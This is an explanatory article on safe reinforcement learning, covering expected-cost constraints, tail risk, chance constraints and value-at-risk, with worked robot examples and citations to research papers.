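# Chance, Tail-Risk and Per-Step Constraints in Safe Reinforcement Learning

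## Reinforcement learning with a limit on expected cost

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. Each action changes the agent's surroundings and earns a score, and over many repetitions the agent shifts toward actions that earn higher scores. Engineers have applied the method to games, robots, data-centre cooling and the fine-tuning of language models. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep harm within bounds. Researchers usually add a second number, called a cost, and limit how much of it the agent may accumulate on average.

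A limit on expected cost is too weak for some purposes, so researchers have proposed stricter limits on the probability of failure, the worst outcomes, every episode or every step. The terminology and many of the techniques for these stricter limits come from the expected-cost problem.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a), and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a requirement that the state contain everything about the past that affects the future.

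The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives a small example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. Searching finds the most cans but drains the battery, and if the battery dies, somebody has to rescue the robot.

In this simplified version of the example, with invented numbers, the robot cannot wait, and it always searches when its battery is high. A search collects two cans unless the battery dies. Searching on a high battery leaves it low with probability ½. Searching on a low battery drains it completely with probability ½, in which case the robot collects nothing on that step and the rescuers return it fully charged. Recharging takes one step and earns nothing. The robot's only decision is whether to search or recharge when the battery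 is low.

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, after which the environment resets. If a task has no natural end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 keeps the total reward finite by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

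The value function V(s) is the expected discounted reward that a policy collects from state s onward. It satisfies the Bellman recursion, which equates the value of a state with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next:

V(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

For the robot that always searches, with γ = 0.9, this gives two equations in two unknowns:

V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [½ V(high) + ½ V(low)]

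V(low) = 1 + 0.9 × [½ V(high) + ½ V(low)]

The solution is V(high) = 15.5 and V(low) = 14.5. A robot that recharges whenever the battery is low has V(high) ≈ 13.8. If only reward matters, the robot should therefore keep searching when the battery is low and let people rescue it.

### Cost as a second signal

Sutton and Barto discourage this with a reward of −3 for each rescue. Safe reinforcement learning more often leaves the reward unchanged and records the harm separately, as a cost c(s, a). In *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe-learning methods, a robot incurs a cost when it hits an obstacle, breaks a speed limit, leaves a permitted region or touches the ground with the wrong limb.

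The cumulative cost C is the sum of these costs over one episode, discounted or not. C is a random quantity. Even with a fixed policy, the transitions involve chance and so may the policy's own choices, which means that C has a whole distribution of possible values. Take the always-searching robot on a shift of eight steps, starting with a full battery, and charge one unit per rescue without discounting. The battery changes level with probability ½ at each step, and every second change is a breakdown, so the distribution follows from counting coin flips:

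| Rescues in the shift (C) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3.5% | 32.8% | 49.2% | 14.1% | 0.4% |

The mean, E[C], is 1.75 rescues. The 95% quantile is the smallest level that C exceeds with probability at most 5%, which here is 3 rescues. The tail is the far end of the distribution, here the few shifts with the most rescues.

The usual safety problem uses only the mean. It asks for the policy that maximizes expected reward among those that keep the expected cost within a budget d:

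maximize E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[C] ≤ d

A Markov decision process with such an expected-cost constraint is called a constrained Markov decision process. It can have several costs, each with its own budget. Some authors constrain the average cost per step instead of the discounted total, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists both variants. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, says the book deals with a single controller that has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput in a network.

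### Why the expectation became the standard

Tomilin and colleagues call the bound on expected cumulative cost the most widely adopted form in the field. Much of its appeal is mathematical convenience. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that expected cost has the same structure as the value function for reward, so methods that work for one also work for the other. In the robot example, the expected discounted number of rescues for the always-searching policy comes from the same two equations above, with the immediate rewards 2 and 1 replaced by the immediate expected costs 0 and ½. Starting from a full battery, it is 2.25 for this policy and zero for the policy that recharges.

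Expected cost is also linear in how often the agent does what. Define the occupancy measure x(s, a) as the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s:

x(s, a) = Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

(Many papers multiply this by 1 − γ, so that the entries sum to one.) Expected reward is then Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) and expected cost is Σ x(s, a) c(s, a), both plain weighted sums. The numbers x(s, a) can't be arbitrary, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. With ρ(s) for the probability of starting in s, that bookkeeping condition is linear too:

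Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′), where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′)

If the transition probabilities are known and the states are few, the whole constrained problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (Geibel, 2006) describes adding the constraint as adding one more line to the unconstrained program. The solution gives the policy directly. In each state, the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its x(s, a), as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains.

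If the robot is allowed at most d = 1 expected discounted rescue, always searching exceeds the limit, with an expected cost of 2.25. Always recharging has zero cost but leaves the whole allowance unused. The linear program returns a policy between the two. When the battery is low, the robot searches with probability 0.54 and otherwise recharges, which gives an expected reward of about 14.55 and an expected cost of exactly 1.

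The coin flip is typical of constrained problems. An unconstrained problem always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, but under a constraint the best policy may have to randomize and may depend on where the agent starts. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that with M constraints there is an optimal policy that needs at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With a single budget, that means randomizing between two actions in at most one state. In experiments on randomly generated problems with 2 to 50 states, Geibel was surprised that a method restricted to deterministic policies performed about as well as the linear program. He then found that the linear program's policies very rarely randomized.

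### A price on cost

A third convenience matters most in practice, because it turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one. Introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, a price per unit of cost, and consider

L(π, λ) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] − λ (E[C] − d)

Since expectations add, and provided that reward and cost have the same discount factor, maximizing this over policies is the same as solving an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward r − λc. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can do that without modification. What remains is to find the right price, and training usually does so by trial. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the usual update, in which η is a small step size:

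λ ← λ + η (E[C] − d), with λ never allowed below zero

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the policy's expected cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. In practice, an algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that, with the best penalty weight, the penalized problem has the same optimal value as the original. The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy meets the constraints with room to spare. The result is not obvious, because expected reward and expected cost are not concave or convex functions of the policy, and such problems can have a gap even with the best weight. But the set of achievable occupancy measures is convex, so for any two policies there is a third whose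 expected reward and cost are a weighted average of theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, which is enough to close the gap. The paper also shows that restricting the policy to a neural network leaves only a small gap, as long as the network can approximate any policy closely.

In the robot example, switching from recharging to searching collects about 1.71 more cans but requires 2.25 more rescues, or 0.76 cans per rescue. With a multiplier of 0.76, the maximum of L is 14.55, which equals the optimum of the constrained problem, so the gap is zero. The best policy always searches if the multiplier is any lower, with a cost of 2.25, and always recharges if it is any higher, with a cost of zero. At 0.76, these two policies and all their mixtures tie, including mixtures that exceed the cost limit. Knowing the right multiplier is therefore not enough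 to determine the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the zero gap that a constrained problem is no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. That is fair for the optimal value, but it somewhat understates the difficulty of recovering a policy.

The same jump explains why designers prefer a budget to a hand-set penalty. Paternain and colleagues observe that a penalty weight has no straightforward relation to the cost of the resulting policy. Raising the robot's penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.7 leaves its policy unchanged, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 switches it to a different policy. With a budget, a designer can specify "no more than one rescue" without knowing that the switch happens at 0.76. The multiplier update moves the weight toward that value. If each step solved for the policy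 exactly, however, the weight would keep hovering around 0.76 and the policy would keep switching, meeting the budget only on average. Gradual policy updates reduce this problem.

### Policy gradients

The linear program needs known transition probabilities and one variable for every pair of state and action, so it cannot be used for a robot with continuous joint angles. The policy for such a robot is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and a policy-gradient method improves it from samples. The agent runs some episodes with the current policy. For each action it took, the algorithm estimates the advantage A(s, a), which is how much more reward follows from that action than from the policy's typical behaviour in the same state. The algorithm then moves θ a small step along the gradient E[ Σ γᵗ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) A(sₜ, aₜ) ], where ∇ denotes the derivative with respect to θ,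 so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the rest less probable. The transition probabilities do not appear in the gradient because they do not depend on θ, so the agent needs no model of its surroundings. The same formula with cost in place of reward gives the gradient of E[C], and subtracting λ times that from the reward gradient gives the gradient of L.

A gradient is only a local, straight-line approximation, and a long step can wreck a policy. Trust-region methods therefore cap how far the new policy may move from the old one, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how much two probability distributions differ. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, used such a cap to handle the budget without a slowly adapting price. Each update maximizes an estimate of the new policy's reward, subject to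 an estimate of its expected cost staying within d. They proved that if the cap is κ, the new policy's true expected cost is at most

d + √(2κ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest size, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage relative to the old policy. This is a real guarantee during training, which the multiplier method lacks, but a loose one. At γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, and with κ = 0.01 the permitted overshoot comes to about 1,400 times ε. The proof also assumes exact advantages, whereas a working algorithm has only estimates.

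### What the mean leaves out

All of these methods control only the expected cost, which doesn't show how often high costs occur. The robot averages 1.75 rescues per eight-step shift, but about one shift in seven has three or more. Tomilin and colleagues count a policy as safe if its cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25. A policy that costs 24 in every episode meets this limit, and so does one that costs 0 in 123 episodes and 600 in the other five, for an average of about 23.4.

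The two policies differ in how widely the distribution of C spreads and how far its tail reaches, and E[C] ≤ d places no separate limit on either. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) bound the probability that the same random cost exceeds a limit, using its variance as well as its mean. The complaint behind such work dates back at least to 2006, when Geibel noted that one could argue the expectation makes no sense for his example of a battery-powered robot that collects items, because the designer wants the robot never to run out of energy, or to do so with at most some stated probability.

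## What a limit on expected cost allows

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes, and its average cumulative cost C must stay within a limit of d = 2. The fast route crosses a loading yard. C is 0 in 99% of episodes, but in the other 1% a forklift hits the robot and C is 150, so the mean is 1.5. The slow route goes around the yard over rough ground, and wear makes C exactly 2 every time. Both routes satisfy E[C] ≤ 2, but the fast one earns more reward because the robot completes more deliveries, so an agent that maximizes reward within the limit takes it in every episode. Over 100 episodes, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

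The general objection to expected-cost constraints has four premises:

1. The constraint E[C] ≤ d restricts the distribution of C only through its mean.
2. Among the policies that meet the budget, training looks for the one with the highest reward.
3. In some tasks, the policies with the highest reward run a small risk of disaster.
4. Low costs in other episodes do not make up for a disaster.

It follows that in such tasks a policy can be optimal, meet its budget and still be unacceptable.

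The first two premises restate the constrained problem. As Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) point out in *WCSAC*, it follows that an expectation-based method selects a policy with higher reward and more variable costs over a steadier one with lower reward, as long as both meet the limit. The third premise depends on the task. The fourth is a value judgement, and most of the disagreement is about it. A cost of 150 for a collision means that one collision is exactly as bad as 75 trips on the slow route. If that is true, the fast route does less harm on average and the robot is right to take it. Anyone who still objects must believe either that this cost is too low or that harms in different episodes should not be added up.

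Measurements support the first premise. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained agents on simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25, then ran each finished policy for 100 episodes. On one task, Constrained Policy Optimization had a mean cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139 and accounted for almost three quarters of the total cost. The result is weaker evidence for the third premise, because this agent earned a reward of only 2.9. Three other methods earned about 25 on the same task, but their mean costs of 47 to 52 exceeded even the average limit.

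Excesses can also be frequent and small. In an experiment in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022), an agent that met its average-cost budget exceeded the threshold in about 35% of episodes. Yang and colleagues give a two-step example in which each move costs 1 and the budget is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step costs 1.8 on average but exceeds the budget with probability 0.81. The excess is only 0.05, so the example illustrates how often a policy can overshoot more than how badly.

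### What the mean does guarantee

If costs are never negative, a limit on the mean does restrict large costs somewhat. Take any level ℓ > 0, and let 1{C ≥ ℓ} equal 1 when C is at least ℓ and 0 otherwise. Then

C ≥ ℓ × 1{C ≥ ℓ}

in every episode, because the right-hand side is ℓ when C reaches ℓ and zero when it doesn't. Taking the expectation of both sides and dividing by ℓ gives Markov's inequality:

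P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ E[C] / ℓ

With a budget of 2, Markov's inequality allows at most 20% of episodes to cost 10 or more, and at most 1.3% to cost 150 or more. The fast route reaches its own bound exactly, since its expected cost is 1.5 and it costs 150 in 1.5/150 = 1% of episodes. A sharper bound therefore needs more information than the mean, such as the variance, which Tangri and Calliess use.

Markov's inequality can guarantee that at most 1% of episodes cost 10 or more, but only if the designer holds the mean cost to 0.1, a twentieth of the original budget. That rules out the slow route, which never costs 10 but has a mean cost twenty times this limit. It still permits a policy that costs 1,000 in one episode out of 10,000.

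A similar bound holds for the average cost of the worst episodes. The worst fraction α of episodes contributes α times its average cost to the overall mean, so its average can be at most E[C]/α. Under a budget of 2, the worst 1% of episodes may average as much as 200. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves a version of this bound with an extra term for errors in the learned cost estimates.

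Both bounds fail when costs can be negative, as they can in some methods for training language models. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) study systems in which a learned model scores each answer and a score of zero or less counts as safe. Two answers with scores of −10 and +5 meet an average limit of zero, although the second is unsafe. The paper calls this "safety compensation". One experiment started from a language model whose average score was already below the limit, while nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer, but training that penalized each unsafe answer separately reduced the number of unsafe answers.

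### Mixing a reckless policy with a harmless one

An agent can also meet an average limit by occasionally behaving recklessly. Suppose a reckless policy costs 40 on average and earns a reward of 45, while an idle policy costs nothing and earns 5. If the agent picks the reckless policy with probability p at the start of each episode, its expected cost is 40p. A budget of 2 allows p = 0.05, and the mixture then earns 0.05 × 45 + 0.95 × 5 = 7 on average.

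A careful policy that costs exactly 2 in every episode and earns 6 would earn less than this mixture on average. The optimal agent favours the policy that gains the most reward over being idle per unit of expected cost. The reckless policy gains 40 for a cost of 40, or 1 per unit, while the careful one gains 1 for a cost of 2, or 0.5 per unit. The agent therefore follows the reckless policy in 5% of its episodes, which uses its whole cost budget.

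The can-collecting robot's best policy under a budget was also a mixture. A proof in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) uses the same arithmetic to mix a policy with an action known to be safe, giving the policy the largest weight that keeps a pessimistic estimate of the average cost at the threshold.

Sometimes the agent gains nothing from the extra risk. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) gives an example with two steps and a budget B. The first step costs either B or nothing, each with probability ½, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can incur another cost of B for a reward x or do nothing. If only the expected cost must stay within B, taking the reward with probability ½ is optimal, and it costs B on average but 2B in a quarter of episodes. A policy that remembers the first cost can instead take the reward only when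 that cost was zero. It also earns x/2 on average, but it costs exactly B in every episode. The two policies have the same expected reward and expected cost, so the constrained problem does not favor the steadier one.

McMahan and Zhu then make the overshoot arbitrarily large by making the first cost rarer and larger. This version is a weaker objection to limiting expected cost, since no policy could have avoided the large cost.

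### Repairs that keep the expectation

The simplest fix is to lower the budget. In the two-route example, lowering it to 1.75 makes things worse, because that rules out the slow route and leaves the fast one. Jung and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two paths to a goal, where the path with the lower mean cost has the longer tail. A budget below 1.5 stops the robot from always taking the fast route. But if the robot can also stay in its depot at zero cost, a budget of 0.75 still lets it cross the yard in half its episodes. In McMahan and Zhu's problem, the agent keeps exceeding B until the budget is lowered to B/2. At that budget it earns nothing, although the policy with a memory earns x/2 without ever exceeding B.

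In practice, training with a lower budget sometimes produces a safe policy. Tetteh and Fleming trained agents on two simulated running tasks in which each step above a speed limit costs 1. They used budgets of 25, 10 and 5, and called a policy safe if its worst 10% of episodes averaged a cost of no more than 25. A Lagrange-multiplier method produced a safe policy on one task at a budget of 10 and on the other at 5. A second method produced a safe policy on only one of the tasks. Each setting had a single training run, so the results show that a lower budget can produce a safe policy, but not how reliably it does so.

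The same researchers did not get this result on a navigation task with many hazards, where they tried four other families of stricter constraints. As each one penalized cost more heavily, reward fell toward zero, while the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes stayed above about 130. They suggest that the tail can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A runner can slow down and keep moving forward, whereas the navigating robot may have to cross hazardous areas.

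Another fix is to assign a higher cost to collisions. If a collision costs K instead of 150, the fast route has a mean cost of 0.01K, which exceeds the budget of 2 once K is above 200. With the depot available, setting K to 2,000 still allows the fast route in 10% of episodes, but the probability of a collision falls to 0.1% per episode. In general, with a budget of d, that probability is at most d/K by Markov's inequality, so a designer can make it as small as desired by raising K. This also resolves the objection if the only complaint is that the original cost was too low.

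The drawback is that ordinary costs count toward the same limit. At K = 2,000, the 2 units of wear on the slow route count as much as a 0.1% chance of a collision. Assigning a high cost to a rare event also makes the average cost hard to estimate. If collisions happen in 0.1% of episodes, the true average collision cost is 2. About 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain no collisions and give an estimate of zero, while the rest give an estimate of at least 20. *BCPPO* (2026), which introduces a training method for tail risk, also notes that some cost estimates are based on little data because the events are rare.

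A designer can keep wear out of the calculation by giving collisions a cost and a budget of their own. The price then no longer matters, and the natural choice is to charge 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If failure means exceeding a cost limit ℓ, the expected charge is

E[1{C > ℓ}] = 1 × P(C > ℓ) + 0 × P(C ≤ ℓ) = P(C > ℓ)

The expected value of this new cost is the probability of a violation. With ℓ = 10 and a budget of 0.005, the slow route is allowed, but the fast route is not because its violation probability is 0.01. The robot could still meet the budget by taking the fast route in half its episodes and the slow route in the rest.

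For the expected cost to equal the probability of failure, the agent must incur a cost of 1 at most once per episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) ensures this by assigning that cost when the agent enters an unsafe state from which it cannot return to safety. The total is then either 0 or 1. With discounting, a late failure adds less than 1 to the total.

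If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, the expected cost is instead the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows that a limit on this number also limits the failure probability, but that the two constraints are not equivalent. A policy that enters a forbidden area in 1% of episodes and stays there for 50 steps each time has a failure probability of 0.01, but it averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, which is fifty times a limit of 0.01.

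Mestres and colleagues write the limits on cumulative cost and failure probability as expectations of different functions of the whole episode. The weakness of the usual constraint therefore comes from the quantity it averages. *SteinGate* (2026) instead averages a smooth function of the total cost, and a designer can shape that function to emphasize part of the distribution. Peng and colleagues average only the positive part of each score, so very safe answers cannot offset unsafe ones.

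Changing the quantity loses some of the convenience of expected cost. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, point out that whether C exceeds a limit depends on the whole episode, so the constraint is no longer linear in the occupancy measure. The cost for entering an unsafe state keeps the constraint linear, because the agent incurs it at a single step. A cost incurred only on failure is also a sparse training signal, because it is zero in most episodes.

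### When an average is the right target

Expected cost is the right quantity to limit when costs add up across episodes, as fuel use and mechanical wear do. An operator who buys fuel for thousands of trips cares about the total, which is the number of trips times the average per trip. If the trips are independent, the relative error in predicting that total shrinks with the square root of the number of trips.

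Suppose C in the two-route example is a repair bill, and the operator pays for 10,000 episodes from one account. The slow route costs exactly 20,000 in total. The fast route costs 15,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,500, and the chance that it costs more than 20,000 is less than one in a thousand. The operator should choose the fast route, and a constraint that forbade it would waste money.

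This defence holds only if the account can absorb a bad episode and the bad episodes do not all happen together. If one software fault could send every robot into a forklift on the same day, running more robots would not make the total more predictable. A limit on average fuel use is suitable only for the depot as a whole. As McMahan and Zhu remark, a car cannot run on expected gas, and fuel saved on other trips does not help a driver whose tank is empty.

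## Chance constraints: limits on the probability of failure

A driver with a nearly empty tank needs to know how likely the car is to run dry before the next filling station. A chance constraint limits that kind of probability directly. One form applies to the cumulative cost C of an episode, with a cost limit ℓ and a permitted violation probability δ:

P(C > ℓ) ≤ δ

The other applies to a set F of forbidden states, such as positions inside an obstacle, and limits the probability of ever entering F during an episode of T steps:

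P(sₜ ∈ F for at least one t ≤ T) ≤ δ

Wachi and colleagues call this second form a joint chance constraint, the usual name in control theory, because it covers all the steps together. Each form can express the other. If a step costs 1 in F and 0 elsewhere, and ℓ is 0, then C exceeds ℓ exactly when the agent enters F at least once. Conversely, if costs are never negative, the forbidden condition can be that the accumulated cost already exceeds ℓ.

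### The same limit as a quantile

The constraint on C is also a limit on a quantile. Value-at-risk (VaR), a term from finance, is the smallest level that C exceeds with probability at most δ:

VaR(C) = min { z : P(C > z) ≤ δ }

The constraint P(C > ℓ) ≤ δ holds exactly when VaR(C) ≤ ℓ. If P(C > ℓ) ≤ δ, then ℓ is one of the levels z in the definition of VaR(C), so the smallest of them, VaR(C), is at most ℓ. Conversely, suppose VaR(C) ≤ ℓ. Raising a level cannot make C more likely to exceed it, so P(C > ℓ) is at most P(C > VaR(C)), which is at most δ by definition.

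The 95% quantile of the number of rescues is 3 for the can-collecting robot that always searches. This is the VaR at δ = 5%, so the robot meets the constraint for ℓ = 3 but breaks it for ℓ = 2.

VaR is a quantile, so it can jump when δ changes slightly. The delivery robot's fast route has a cost of 150 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so its VaR is 0 at δ = 1% and 150 at δ = 0.9%.

### Joint and per-step limits

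A per-step chance constraint, which control engineers call stage-wise, requires P(sₜ ∈ F) ≤ δ separately for every t. This is much weaker than a joint constraint with the same δ. Suppose two robots each have a 1% chance of being in F at each of 50 steps. The first robot's failures are independent from step to step, so it enters F in about 39% of episodes. The second is in F for all 50 steps in 1% of episodes and never enters F in the rest. The per-step constraint does not distinguish between them.

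Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, argue that for tasks of finite length, a guarantee on the whole trajectory is usually more meaningful than per-step limits. They say per-step limits are popular in endless tasks because, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, show that a joint constraint over an endless task can still be met if the probability of a first failure at step t shrinks fast enough. If that probability is 0.5% at the first step and halves at each later step, the total probability of failure over all time is 1%.

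Planners often replace the joint constraint with a simpler one. Let N be the number of steps that an episode spends in F. In every episode, the indicator 1{N ≥ 1} is at most N, because it equals 1 when N is 1 or more and 0 when N is 0. Taking expectations gives the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality:

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] = Σ P(sₜ ∈ F)

A planner that keeps the sum of the per-step failure probabilities at or below δ therefore meets the joint constraint. This sum equals the expected total cost when each forbidden step has a cost of 1, so methods for expected-cost constraints apply. A planner can also divide δ among the individual steps, which is called risk allocation. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) adjusts each step's share while the controller is running.

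How much the union bound overstates the risk follows from an identity:

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) × E[N | N ≥ 1]

The bound is too high by a factor equal to the average number of forbidden steps in a failed episode. That factor is 1, making the bound exact, if the first failure ends the episode, and it is close to 1 if failures are rare and independent. For example, ten independent steps with a 0.1% risk each give a bound of 1% and a true probability of 0.996%.

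The bound becomes very loose when a failure lasts many time steps. Suppose a robot drifts into an obstacle region in 1% of episodes and stays there for five seconds. A planner that checks its position once a second gets a bound of 5%. Ten checks a second give 50%, and a hundred give 500%, although the robot's behaviour is the same. Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, describe this double counting and the opposite problem, that widely spaced checks can miss a robot cutting a corner. They instead add up the probability of *entering* a collision during each interval, and this estimate improves as the intervals shrink.

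Cordiano and colleagues use the same idea to make the sum exact. They count only the first forbidden step of each episode, so the expected count is the probability of ever failing. This requires one bit of memory to record whether the episode has been safe so far.

### Why the past matters

Suppose an episode has three steps, and at each step the agent chooses whether to go fast or be careful. A fast step incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.3, and a careful step incurs the same cost with probability 0.1. The agent wants to take as many fast steps as possible while keeping the probability that its total cost exceeds ℓ = 1 to at most δ = 0.08.

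If the agent fixes its schedule in advance, only the number of fast steps matters:

| Fast steps in the schedule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation probability | 0.028 | 0.064 | 0.132 | 0.216 |

If the agent chooses its speeds in advance, it can take one fast step. It can take more if it reacts to what has happened, going fast until it incurs its first cost and then being careful. Under this policy, it always takes the first step fast, takes the second fast with probability 0.7 and the third with probability 0.49, which makes 2.19 fast steps on average. The violation probability is only 0.078.

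The ordinary state does not contain the information this policy needs. The remedy is to add the unspent part of the cost limit, b, to the state. It starts at ℓ and falls by the cost of each step, and the agent has broken the limit once b is negative. In this budget-augmented state, the violation probability q satisfies a Bellman recursion:

qₜ(s, b) = E[ qₜ₊₁(s′, b − c) ]

After the last step, q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. For the policy above, working backward gives:

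| Unspent limit b | Before step 3 | Before step 2 | Before step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.03 | 0.3 × 0.19 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.078 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 | cannot occur |
| −1 | 1 | cannot occur | cannot occur |

With discounted costs, Wachi and colleagues rescale the remaining budget at every step, so that b becomes (b − c)/γ. If costs can take any value, so can b, and it has to be rounded to a finite grid. Lu and Yi round the initial limit down and every cost up, so rounding never makes a policy look safer than it is. They also use the recursion to bound how much data a learner needs. The table can get large because it needs an entry for every combination of state, step and budget level. A joint constraint on forbidden states needs a smaller table, since the safe-so-far bit replaces the budget level.

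### Severity, and what happens after a failure

The best-known objection to a chance constraint is that it does not depend on how far an episode exceeds the limit. With ℓ = 10, the fast route's violation probability is 0.01 whether a collision has a cost of 150 or 15,000, although its mean cost rises from 1.5 to 150. At δ = 0.01, the route with the 15,000-cost collision meets the chance constraint but breaks an expected-cost budget of 2. Conversely, a route with a cost of 11 in one episode out of ten has a mean cost of 1.1, which is within the budget, but it exceeds ℓ ten times as often as δ permits. So neither constraint implies the other. A designer who cares about severity can add a second chance constraint with a higher cost limit, or limit the conditional value-at-risk, a stricter substitute that averages the costs in the tail.

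If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality ensures that a mean cost of at most δℓ satisfies the chance constraint, though the converse does not hold. Lu and Yi measured how much reward is lost by constraining the mean instead, using one small simulated power grid in which a battery charges and discharges and the cost measures overloaded lines. The best policy under the chance constraint earned 4.464, and the best under the substitute earned 4.455, a loss of about 0.2%. Khonji (2023), in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs*, notes that the loss from such substitutes can be arbitrarily large.

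A chance constraint also gives the agent no reason to be careful once an episode has failed. In the three-step example, the agent incurs a cost on both of the first two steps with probability 0.03. It can then go fast on the third step without raising the violation probability, which increases the average number of fast steps from 2.19 to 2.22.

An agent can even save effort by failing early. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, simulated a robot that had to reach a target among obstacles with probability 0.6 while using as little drive effort as possible. On one map, the robot following the standard solution used an average effort of 16.4 in successful runs and 0.96 in failed ones, where it mostly stayed near the start. It was allowed to fail 40% of the time, and it used the least effort in those runs by not trying to reach the target.

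Their alternative minimizes effort over the successful runs only, which requires adding the effort used so far to the state. The remaining failures came mostly from risky manoeuvres close to obstacles. On the first map, the average effort of successful runs only fell from 16.4 to 16.2, but on another it fell from 9.21 to 7.04. They consider the standard version reasonable when a violation is reversible, as when an office reaches 26 °C on a summer afternoon. It makes less sense for an airline, because the fuel left unburned after a crash is of no benefit.

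### Why averaging two safe policies can be unsafe

Optimization is easier when the permitted policies form a convex set, meaning that any average of two permitted policies is also permitted. Chance constraints generally lack this property. For example, suppose a task has two steps and ℓ = 1, and at each step a risky action has cost 1 and a safe action has cost 0. A policy that takes the risky action only at the first step has a total cost of 1 and never exceeds the limit, and the same is true of a policy that takes it only at the second step. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that independently takes the risky action with probability 0.5 at each step. This policy has a total cost of 2 in a quarter of episodes, which violates the constraint for any δ below 0.25.

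If the agent instead flips one coin at the start and follows the chosen policy to the end, it never violates the limit. Yet it takes each action at each step as often as the agent that flips two coins, so the two have the same occupancy measure. The violation probability therefore isn't a function of the occupancy measure, and the linear program for expected cost can't express it. Adding the remaining part of the limit to the state solves this, because the two agents then differ in how often they take a risky action when none of the limit remains. The constraint is again linear in the occupancy measure over this larger state space.

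### Planning with a known model

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can compute a policy without trial and error. One application is space missions, where a failure can end the mission and signals from Earth may arrive too late to help. In *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram treated the landing and first drive of a proposed Mars rover as four successive decisions. They minimized the driving distance while keeping the probability of mission failure below a chosen bound.

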